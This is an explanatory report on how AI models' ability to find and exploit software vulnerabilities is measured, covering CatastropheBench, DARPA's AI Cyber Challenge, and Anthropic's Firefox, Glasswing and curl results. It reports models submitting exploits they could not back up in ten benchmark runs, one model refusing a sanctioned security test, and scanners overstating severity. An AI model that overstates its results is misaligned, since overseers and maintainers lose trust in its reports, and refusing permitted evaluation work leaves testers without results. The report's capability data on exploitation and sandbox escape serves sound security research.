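Some newer tests keep the oracle but do not guarantee that a flaw exists. One is Irregular's FrontierCyber, which sets fixed objectives on real systems. CatastropheBench, from the security company ZeroPath, is simpler and stricter. *Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026) describes the design. The agent gets the exact version and source code of a current program that much of the internet relies on, and has to run code of its choice on the machine hosting that program. Nobody has planted a flaw, the agent has no internet access, and the instructions do not say whether a way in exists. The seven programs include the web servers nginx and Apache httpd, the database PostgreSQL and the browser Firefox.

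To succeed, the agent has to make the target run a small program that prints a freshly generated secret and leaves a matching entry in a log. A convincing report or a crash does not count. The agent submits one finished exploit, and the harness replays it against new copies of the target, including a version built for a different distribution. ZeroPath expects a score of zero and treats anything higher as a security incident, because it would mean that a model had found and exploited a real zero-day.

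ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026), a later post, reports the first results. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 each failed in all 19 of their runs. They also failed on versions of the same software from 2010 and 2015, which ZeroPath had included because people generally assume that old software is easier to break. Most runs ended with the model acknowledging that it had no working exploit, but in ten of the 38 the model submitted an exploit anyway. The oracle rejected all ten, which ZeroPath's staff would otherwise have had to investigate as claimed zero-day exploits.

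Several things could explain these zeros. Claude Opus 5 refused to attempt the task in 10 of its 19 runs, and those refusals don't measure its skill. The number of runs is also small. There were 19 targets (seven current programs and six from each of the two earlier years), so each model probably had one attempt at each. A model with a 10% chance of success on each current target would still score zero on all seven 48% of the time. By comparison, Anthropic needed about a thousand runs to find what it found in OpenBSD.

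There may also have been nothing to find, an explanation that CTFs rule out. ZeroPath chose releases with no publicly known flaw of the required kind, and some may have none. Some evidence suggests that nginx did have one. *CatastropheBench* (Lunetta, Karger and Valentine, 2026) gives the tested version as 1.31.1. Gentoo's *nginx* (2026), a security notice from a Linux distribution, lists every version before 1.31.3-r1 as vulnerable and says the worst flaw could allow an attacker to run code. In June, more than a month before ZeroPath published its results, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerabilities in NGINX* (2026) had warned of flaws that allow this only under certain conditions. The models may therefore have missed a real flaw in nginx, or the flaw may have been unusable in the configuration that ZeroPath ran, and the score would be the same either way.

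Controls can rule out some of these explanations. ZeroPath includes two deliberately vulnerable targets to confirm that the harness can register a success, so a broken grader is an unlikely cause of the zeros. Lunetta and colleagues intended the old releases as a further control, because people have since found and fixed flaws in them. The models' failure there is more informative than their failure on current software, since there was probably something to find. But a control like this is supposed to produce some successes, and when it produces none, it is hard to tell a lack of ability from too few attempts or a poor harness.

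Lunetta and colleagues also describe a better control, a version of the publishing software WordPress with a serious flaw that became public too recently for the models to have learned about it in training. With that target, the lack of a flaw could not explain a failure, and memory could not explain a success. ZeroPath does not mention this control in its first results.

In Valentine, a zero means only that particular agents did not get code to run on particular targets within a particular time. A different system might do better on the same code. AISLE claims that this happened with curl in August 2026, when it found six vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had publicly reported none. This is the company's own account of beating its competitors, but the CVE entries show that the earlier zeros did not mean the code was free of vulnerabilities.

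A test without guaranteed flaws is easier to interpret if it has many targets and gives credit for partial success. Carlini and colleagues describe one that Anthropic regularly runs on about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where input enters the software. It grades the worst crash from one, a basic crash, to five, complete control of the program. Claude Opus 4.6 got no further than level three, which it reached once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the first two levels and took complete control of ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6 would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test of complete control, even though it could already cause many lesser failures.

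Mythos Preview took complete control at ten of the 7,000 entry points, or about one in 700. At that rate, it would have scored zero about 99% of the time if Anthropic had tested only seven entry points picked at random. The two tests are not directly comparable, because CatastropheBench's seven targets are whole programs, each with many places to attack, and its agents may spend longer on each. But a model that can take over real, fully patched software could easily score zero on a test with so few targets.

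## Can flaws planted in real projects stand in for natural ones?

A score of zero is easier to interpret when test organisers have planted a flaw in the software. Unlike an old flaw, a new planted one has no published write-up that a model could have memorised. Organisers can also plant as many flaws as they like, whereas natural flaws with a known cause and trigger are scarce. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* that even carefully assembled collections of natural flaws, such as Magma, are still fairly small.

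Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, or the tools that find them easily may not be the ones that find natural flaws easily. Fuzzing researchers studied this before language models were good at security work. More recently, in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the same AI systems found both planted and natural flaws in the same code.

### How to plant a flaw

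LAVA, a tool from 2016, plants flaws automatically. It runs a program on a sample input and traces each byte of that input, looking for bytes that reach some point in the program but hardly affect what the program does. It then adds code at that point that corrupts memory if those bytes equal a particular number, and checks that the right input causes a crash and that ordinary inputs don't. Its best-known product, LAVA-M, consists of four small utilities, one of which contains more than 2,000 planted flaws. According to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018), fairly simple techniques could soon find every flaw in LAVA-M because the flaws all follow one pattern.

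With this pattern, the compiled program has to contain the number it compares the input with. Bundt and colleagues gave a popular fuzzer, AFL, a list of the constants in each program. AFL found 15 of 861 planted flaws without the lists and 655 with them. The researchers had also made some flaws harder by requiring three pieces of the input, x, y and z, to satisfy an equation such as xy − z = C, where C is a constant. Some fuzzers got round this by setting two of the values to 0 or 1. If x and y are both 0, the equation becomes z = −C, so the fuzzer only has to match a single number.

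Planted code may also have odd variable names or do things that make no sense in the rest of the program. These clues don't help a fuzzer, but they might help a language model reading the source code. If another model writes the flaws, they may just contain different clues. In *Tricky2*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of programs containing bugs written by people alongside bugs added by GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model. They built it partly because models' mistakes tend to differ from people's.

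### Planted flaws near the beaten path

Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers for a total of more than 80 years of processor time and triggered 3,421 distinct planted flaws. Three of the target programs also contained at least 50 previously reported natural flaws, and the fuzzers found none of them.

The set-up explains part of this zero, so a crash count exaggerates the difference between planted and natural flaws. Most of the natural flaws show up only with a sanitizer, which the researchers left out because LAVA's flaws cause a crash without one. In the network tool tcpdump, 17 of the natural flaws required command-line options that the fuzzers never used.

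How close the fuzzers came to the flaws is more informative. Bundt and colleagues defined a program's "main path" as the code that fuzzers typically reach within an hour. Of the 204 flaws planted in the three programs, 172 were at most one step away from it. This is a direct result of the method, because LAVA can only plant flaws along a route that some sample input already takes. By contrast, a fuzzer had to pass through at least two functions off the main path to reach two natural flaws in `file`, a file-identification tool. In the database SQLite, the fuzzers never reached 34% of the code that runs when known inputs trigger its natural flaws.

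There is another reason for the difference, which would apply even if planted flaws looked perfectly natural. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been testing file for years, so its developers had probably already fixed the flaws that were easy to find. A newly planted flaw hasn't been through that filter. (Improved versions of two of the fuzzers did later find three of the four known natural flaws in file, but never more than one in a 24-hour run.)

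These results may not apply directly to AI. A language model can read code that no test input reaches, so a flaw's distance from the main path may matter less. However, the Booz Allen result mentioned earlier (near-perfect scores on a planted flaw and zeros on a natural one) suggests a similar gap for language models, though it involved only one flaw of each kind.

### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

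In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built "cyber reasoning systems" that had to find and fix flaws in open-source software with no human help. The fullest account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include members of the winning team and contest organisers.

In the final, each system received a series of challenges, each with a version of a real project and one or more test drivers, which are small programs that feed input to part of the project. In a "full scan", the system had 12 hours to search the whole codebase. In a "delta scan", it had six hours and also received a set of changes to the code.

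The delta scans showed systems the code changes that contained the planted flaws. These scans accounted for 30 of the final's 63 planted flaws, and the sets of changes were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while the largest codebase had 4.9 million lines. This is a realistic test of checking new code before release, but a much weaker test of finding a flaw that has been in a program for ten years. The contest was also stricter than a CTF because 12 of the 48 challenges that Zhang and colleagues list contained no planted flaw.

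A system could earn points for four things:

- a proof of concept (2 points);
- a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the software (6 points);
- a correct verdict on whether a supplied bug report was genuine (1 point);
- a "bundle" that correctly matched these items to each other (up to 7 points, or a loss of as many if any match was wrong).

The first three lost value over time. If w is the full number of points, a submission earned:

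w × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time))

A patch submitted halfway through was therefore worth 4.5 points. DARPA then multiplied the score for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. Occasional mistakes barely lowered the score, since a system with 90% accuracy lost only 0.01% of its points. At 40% accuracy, it lost 13%.

### Results and conflicting counts

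In the August 2024 semifinal, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on versions of the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, SQLite, the automation server Jenkins and the document tool Apache Tika. The systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. Carney, who managed the programme, gives the total planted as 59 in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, so they found 37% and patched 25%. They also found one natural flaw. Trail of Bits (2024), a security company that reached the final, reports that Team Atlanta's system discovered it in SQLite, where the program tries to use an empty memory reference.

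A year later, the seven finalists found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The other figures differ from source to source:

| | Announced at the final | Corrected or alternative count |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 70 | 63 (DARPA's correction) |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
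| Challenges | 53 | 48 (Trail of Bits; Zhang and colleagues) |
| Projects | 28 | 23 (Trail of Bits); 24 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Real flaws found | 18 | 25 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Real flaws patched | 11 | 12 (Zhang and colleagues) |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected total in an editor's note. The same page refers to "63 challenges", but 63 is the number of planted flaws. It also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams identified, although 43 is 68% of all 63 and 80% of the 54 they found. Trail of Bits (2025) counts five fewer challenges and five fewer projects than Carney. The most likely explanation is that Carney includes five projects with one challenge each that are missing from the later counts, but this explanation doesn't appear in any of the sources.

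DARPA's figure of 54 million lines of code counts some projects more than once. Seven of the challenges used Wireshark, a network analyser that adds 4.9 million lines each time. Counting each project once gives roughly 10 million lines.

The contest's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per task, where Carney counts each successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle as a task. Total spending on computing and language models was $359,000, which would imply more than 2,300 successes. But the submission figures in Zhang and colleagues add up to only about 430 correct, non-duplicate successes, or around $830 each, so the $152 figure probably counts duplicates. Dividing the total by the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count (54 planted and 18 real) gives about $5,000 per flaw. That includes the cost of patching and of the seven teams often finding the same flaw, but not development, for which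 each finalist had received $2 million.

### What the winning scores measured

| Team | Score | Flaws proved | Correct patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $57,800 |
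| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 |

(The counts of flaws and patches follow from the submission totals and accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues.)

42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as the winner but came sixth, mainly because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches. Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, showed no activity after the third of the final's seven phases, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Lacrosse's system crashed after producing more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw. Theori also lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions, nearly twice the 8.7 points that separated it from second place.

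Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, kept scoring throughout. The team had built it as several independent systems so that one could fail without stopping the others. Even so, hours before the deadline, the team discovered that Atlantis would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path. The rule was meant for test files, but the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the contest. They estimate that a system that applied only standard techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three. The final scores are therefore a poor guide to which system was best at finding vulnerabilities. The number of flaws each team proved is only somewhat better, since a crashed system can't find anything.

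The patch counts may also be too high. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI patching agents the inputs that triggered the planted flaws. Reviewers then read the patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches only suppressed the crash, and others changed the software's behavior in ways the tests didn't detect.

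### Fuzzing and language models

To gauge how much AI was needed to find the planted flaws, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the test drivers that could reach those flaws. The fuzzer had 16 processor cores and up to six hours per driver, and they counted a flaw as found if any of three runs triggered it.

| Language | Planted flaws | Found by the fuzzer | Found only by the teams | Found by neither |
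|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Conventional fuzzing could thus find 54% of the planted flaws, including three quarters of those in C. The teams found 22 more, probably thanks mainly to language models. Few teams had improved their fuzzing in other ways, yet most found flaws that the ordinary fuzzer missed. One of these teams, All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, added only language models to standard fuzzing. The models helped most where random changes to an input rarely produce anything valid, as with compressed data or a PDF that contains a form. However, the logs are too incomplete to credit each find to a particular technique, and 15 of the 22 came from delta scans, in which the code changes indicated where to look.

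The organisers made most of the flaws in Wireshark and in shadowsocks-libev, a proxy tool, easy for a fuzzer to find, because they wanted those challenges to test patching and the handling of duplicates. These two projects account for 17 of the 63 flaws. The five in shadowsocks-libev are the same mistake repeated within one function, and some systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five together. With fewer flaws like these, the success rate might have been well below 86%. The rise from 37% in the semifinal is also hard to interpret, because both the projects and the flaws had changed.

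Some of the planted flaws were clearly artificial, including three that resembled CTF backdoors and had the word "flag" in the code. Planted flaws can also be unnaturally hard. The two C flaws that nobody found lay behind cryptographic operations that language models kept getting wrong. Some flaws may also have been familiar to the models, since Carney describes the vulnerabilities as "realistic or real". The challenge based on Log4j, a Java logging library, used code from July 2013 and the same type of flaw as Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in 2021. The flaw may well have been Log4Shell itself, which would be covered in any recent model's training data.

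### A known total and an unknown one

The organisers can calculate a success rate for the planted flaws, with 54 of 63 found, but not for the 18 real flaws found, because nobody knows how many real flaws the projects contained.

It is tempting to borrow the rate from the planted flaws. Suppose a search finds n natural flaws and a share r of the planted ones. If natural flaws were equally easy to find, the total number of natural flaws, N, would be about:

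N = n / r

If the systems found natural flaws at the same 86% rate as planted ones, their 18 real finds would imply a total of about 21, leaving only three unfound in about two dozen projects, including OpenSSL, curl and systemd. That is very hard to believe. AISLE later reported six vulnerabilities in curl alone, although some of them may be in newer code. The contest's results would look the same if there had been 360 natural flaws and the systems had found 5% of them.

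Even the number of real flaws found is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues list 25, 10 in C and 15 in Java, while DARPA had announced 18, six in C and 12 in Java. DARPA was still reporting the flaws to maintainers when it published its figure, and the later list may also count crashes separately that DARPA had treated as one flaw.

Java projects made up only about an eighth of the code. They contained 23 of the 63 planted flaws (37%) and an even larger share of the real flaws found, 15 of 25 (60%). One possible reason for the larger share is that earlier fuzzing had been more thorough in C. Zhang and colleagues note that OSS-Fuzz supplies worse sample inputs for the Java projects.

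The planted and real flaws also differed in type. Ten of the 23 planted Java flaws could let an attacker do something useful, such as run commands or reach restricted files. In 14 of the 15 real Java finds, the program ran out of memory or of the stack space it uses to track function calls, which usually only crashes it. In C, four of the ten real finds were arithmetic overflows, in which a result is too large for the space meant to hold it, while nearly all the planted flaws were memory-handling errors. The organisers had chosen their flaws to cover important categories, whereas the real finds were whatever remained in the code and set off an alarm. Nearly all the real finds were unknown to the maintainers, so calling them zero-days is correct, but most were probably much less dangerous than the planted flaws.

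The systems also had trouble fixing the real flaws in C. According to Carney, all 11 patches for real flaws were in Java, and three of them came from systems that had not produced an input that triggered the flaw.

### Did the same teams lead on both?

The best way to test whether planted flaws can stand in for real ones would be to rank the teams separately by how many of each they found. Published results allow only part of this comparison. Team Atlanta says that Atlantis found three of the real flaws in C and three in Java, though this count may include its SQLite find from the semifinal. Carney names Team Atlanta as the winner of the award for most real flaws, and Theori as the winner for Java. Team Atlanta also proved the most flaws overall, and Theori had the highest score for proving flaws in Java.

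This agreement is partly automatic, because the overall counts seem to include real flaws. TechNode Global's *Theori Wins $1.5 Million Prize at DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, for instance, states that Theori's total of 34 included zero-days. The comparison also covers only seven teams, and their systems ran for very different lengths of time.

Fuzzing research doesn't settle the question either. Bundt and colleagues could rank their eight fuzzers on planted flaws, where QSYM found the most in 10 of 16 test programs. None of the eight found any natural flaws, so they couldn't be ranked on those.

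A system could score near zero on planted flaws and still find real ones. DARPA reports that every finalist discovered at least one real vulnerability, including Lacrosse, which earned credit for proving only one flaw in the entire final.

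## What have AI systems found in production software?

The real flaws found in DARPA's contest and the two zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found in V8 were by-products of tests. Other AI systems have searched current software purely to find flaws and report them to the maintainers. Their finds are the most direct evidence of what AI can do to real code, and memorisation can't explain them, because nobody had published anything about these flaws. The table lists the best-known finds in single projects.

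| System | Target | Date | New vulnerabilities | Who confirmed them, and severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep | SQLite | October 2024 | 1 | SQLite's developers; exploitable, according to Google |
| AISLE's system | OpenSSL | January 2026 | 12 | OpenSSL; 1 high, 1 moderate, 10 low |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Firefox | February 2026 | 22 | Mozilla; 14 high |
| Mythos Preview | Firefox | April 2026 | 271 | Mozilla |
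| Mythos Preview | curl | May 2026 | 1 | curl; low |
| AISLE's system | curl | August 2026 | 6 | curl |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner | curl | September 2026 | 1 | curl; high |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner | curl | November 2026 | 5 | curl; all low |

Big Sleep came from two Google teams, Project Zero and DeepMind. SQLite's developers fixed the vulnerability it found on the day Google reported it, before the faulty code had appeared in an official release. Google had given the system recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for similar mistakes that might remain, so the task was closer to one of DARPA's delta scans than to an open search. AISLE's result 15 months later was much broader. AISLE reports that its system found all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed in its January 2026 security release.

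### Finding and exploiting flaws in Firefox

Anthropic's work on Firefox began as a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce a high percentage of past CVEs in old versions of the browser, but Anthropic could not tell how many the model had seen in training, so it tested the model on the current version. After 20 minutes, Opus 4.6 reported a memory error in the JavaScript engine. By the time Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the error and submitted it to Mozilla, the model had produced 50 more inputs that caused crashes.

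Over two weeks, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. All 112 described real faults, but Anthropic counts only 22 of them as vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as high severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

Anthropic then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had submitted and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits. Both worked only because the test environment lacked some of the browser's normal defences, including the sandbox that limits what an attacker can do after taking over a web page. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that finding one cost about a tenth as much.

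A month later, Anthropic repeated the exploit test with Mythos Preview. According to Rathod (2026), the new test used 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had found, with five attempts at each and still no sandbox. Carlini and colleagues report 181 working exploits in 250 attempts, a success rate of 72%. In another 29 attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, an important step towards a full exploit.

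The table compares the two models on Firefox and on Anthropic's test of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source software, described earlier.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox vulnerabilities found | 22 | 271 |
| Working exploits in the Firefox test | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Crashes at the two lowest levels, about 7,000 entry points | 250 to 275 | 595 |
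| Complete takeovers, same entry points | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview found about 12 times as many Firefox vulnerabilities, but the two searches were not equally thorough. The first was a two-week Anthropic project. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reports that, for the second, Mozilla had early access to the model and used it to prepare Firefox 150 for release. On the 7,000 entry points, where both models had the same number of attempts, Mythos Preview caused only a little over twice as many low-level crashes. Crashes are not vulnerabilities, and Firefox is a different kind of target, but this comparison suggests much of the twelvefold increase came from a bigger search.

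The improvement in exploitation is harder to explain by effort, because Opus 4.6 had at least as many attempts as Mythos Preview, or nearly as many. However, Rathod reports that almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two bugs, whichever crash the run had started from. The 72% therefore measures how reliably Mythos Preview could recognise and exploit the best flaws available to it, and is little evidence of how many Firefox flaws an attacker could use. The missing sandbox also matters, although Carlini and colleagues describe a separate case in which Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

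Expert Insights' *Claude's Mythos Model Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, thought Mythos Preview's advance was mainly in lowering costs. His team had found no type of vulnerability that people could discover but the model could not. But according to Epoch AI, the model had not found any entirely new types.

### What the Project Glasswing totals count

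In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview so that they can fix their software before attackers have a similar model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' figures because the details stay private until users have had time to update.

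Anthropic's searches of open-source software are better documented, with running totals on a public dashboard. Some of the May figures are quoted on the Openwall security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), and the November totals are in Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6 times |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2 times |
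| Projects that received a report | 281 | 680 | 2.4 times |
| Patches Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 | 6.5 times |

These totals are a poor measure of progress in AI because the later ones also cover other Claude models, and human work limits most of them. The apparent improvement over five months is a factor of 1.6 or 6.5, depending on which total is used. Six outside security firms check findings for Anthropic, which describes this review as the slowest step. By November the firms had checked 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, and judged 6,009 of them (94.2%) to be valid.

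Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach. The share of findings that are new vulnerabilities in need of a fix is therefore lower. Anthropic also sends the most serious-looking findings for review first, so the remaining 31,590 may be less reliable. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

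The counts also depend on how findings are recorded. In November, three of Anthropic's totals fell because it found that many of its reports duplicated others and stopped counting some findings it had withdrawn. The dashboard then listed about 95 public CVE records, and 37 of them came from three projects (the encryption library wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice). Four findings had two CVE numbers each.

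Severity ratings tend to be lower when they come from the maintainers who have to fix the findings than when they come from the model. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that hired experts had agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and had confirmed that rating for 62.4%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for findings that had both. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that severely. These samples differ, and maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory. Still, when a headline reports thousands of severe vulnerabilities, maintainers will probably rate around four in ten of them lower.

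Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's own figures did not match. The dashboard listed 421 patched findings in late August or early September, while the detailed ledger behind it listed 202. The security writer Bruce Schneier had objected earlier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had patches and that the public had to take the company's word for the rest.

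Part of the reason is the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. Anthropic has tried to make its unpublished findings checkable by posting a cryptographic hash of each description, a fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. Once the description is public, readers can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had written it by the date it posted the hash, but not that the flaw is real. The number of patches has risen a lot since Schneier wrote, but by November it was still only about an eighth of the number of reports.

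### Why more CVEs do not mean a better model

Epoch AI looked for the effect of Mythos Preview in public vulnerability data. It found that high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. The rise coincided closely with the release of Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI warns against treating the rise as a measure of the model's ability, because spending on vulnerability searches increased at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had started a similar programme called Daybreak. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally large search.

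Spending more on runs can hide a model's lower ability. Suppose a weak model has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw in one run, and a strong model has a 5% chance. If the runs are independent, the weak model has a 63% chance of finding the flaw at least once in 100 runs, and the strong model has a 64% chance in 20. Over many such flaws, the two searches would produce almost the same number of CVEs. The strong model would still be the better choice if each of its runs cost less than five times as much as a run of the weak model.

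The choice of targets can have a similar effect. A search of a thousand neglected projects may produce more CVEs than a much more skilful search of OpenBSD. Disclosure delays make it harder to match a rise in CVEs to a particular model, because a CVE published in April may describe a flaw found in February. For this reason, Epoch AI expected CVE counts to keep rising whether or not anyone released a better model.

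To compare models at finding flaws, a tester has to give them the same software and the same budget. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's test on open-source projects may be the closest thing to an unsaturated benchmark of this, although the test also measures exploitation and is not public. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thinks Mythos Preview improved on them there mostly by making fewer false reports and better judging which flaws matter. The severity figures above are a reason to doubt that the model's judgement improved.

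### curl's one low-severity flaw

curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Other AI scanners had already searched it when Mythos Preview's turn came, so it was one of the hardest available tests of whether the new model could find what others had missed. The curl project's lead developer is Daniel Stenberg. According to a passage quoted on bubbles.town, he had signed up to use Mythos Preview himself but, after weeks of delay, was offered a scan run by someone else.

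The scan reported five vulnerabilities. Garrity lists one as confirmed, one as an ordinary bug and three as false positives, while Epoch AI calls all four unconfirmed ones false positives. The confirmed vulnerability had low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, adds that the report described about 20 other bugs clearly and with barely any mistakes. He found no evidence that Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier tools, and concluded that the hype around it was "primarily marketing".

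Stenberg noted that his comparison favored earlier AI tools. They had led to more fixes in curl, but they had searched it first, when it had more flaws and easier ones. A later tool could be much better and still find fewer flaws, so running the tools in sequence on the same code, with fixes in between, can't rank them fairly.

Epoch AI draws a stronger conclusion from the result, that earlier AI systems seemed to have already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview would have found. That may be true of Mythos Preview as it was used in May, but curl still had many flaws. By November, Stenberg had counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl during 2026, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, and a single October release fixed 22. Some of these may be in newer code, and many are too minor for a cautious scan to report. But the May scan probably missed a good deal, perhaps because, as Stenberg presumed,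 it reported only high-confidence findings.

On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher found one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, using the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects. In some circumstances, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading data to it. The curl team rated it high rather than critical because running code this way requires so many conditions that a crash is more likely. Before that, curl had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021. Stenberg presumes that the scanner uses Anthropic's models, but he does not know which ones.

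In November the same scanner sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. The curl team's verdicts were:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last of these described the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified something that needed fixing, although the scanner was right only 11% of the time about whether the problem was a vulnerability. The 91% is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, which also credits some real bugs that maintainers do not regard as security problems. The curl team had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so the same findings might have produced more CVEs a year earlier.

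### From false reports to too many real ones

Stenberg had been much more negative about AI in May 2025. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), he compared the flood of worthless AI-written reports to an attack on the project and said that curl had still not received one valid security report made with AI help. In a weekly email on 13 December that year, he wrote that AI-powered tools had found all three of the curl vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. Two of that week's six reports were still obvious junk.

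The junk reports continued into early 2026, and curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 1 February. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the reports changed from March. Almost all of them now involved AI, but nonsense was no longer a problem. According to a summary of the post on daily.dev, 15 to 16% of the reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, and maintainers of dozens of other large projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, described the same trend in a poll.

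The better reports have overloaded some maintainers. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to the Stenberg post quoted in Willison (2026), *The pressure*. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its members could rest. Since 26 October it has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. It hopes outsiders will help with the work, but public reports also give attackers earlier notice of the flaws. Anthropic reports that some maintainers have also asked it to slow down.

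One likely reason for the improvement is that AI-written reports now often include an input or program that reproduces the problem. Stenberg says that producing one used to be a complicated part of a researcher's job and now takes a prompt or two. The model can run it to check whether a suspected fault really happens, much as a CTF player can check a flag. But no automatic check can decide whether a real fault is a vulnerability, and Stenberg finds that AI systems are still bad at judging this. Many of the reports curl receives depend on bizarre combinations of options that no real application is likely to use.

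Human reporters also have trouble with this distinction. Benchmarks like CyberGym don't test whether a model can make it, because every task starts from a fault that somebody has already classified as a vulnerability. A high score is good evidence that a model can show a fault is real, but it is almost no evidence that the model can tell whether the fault matters.

### Three models, 121 issues and one in common

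Companies' finds are hard to compare because each company searches different software with different tools. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the results of a test that avoided this problem. Echo, a security vendor, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 the same code, harness and validation process. The targets were three widely used open-source packages, which Echo did not name because it was still reporting the flaws.

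The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker could not reach, 121 distinct issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

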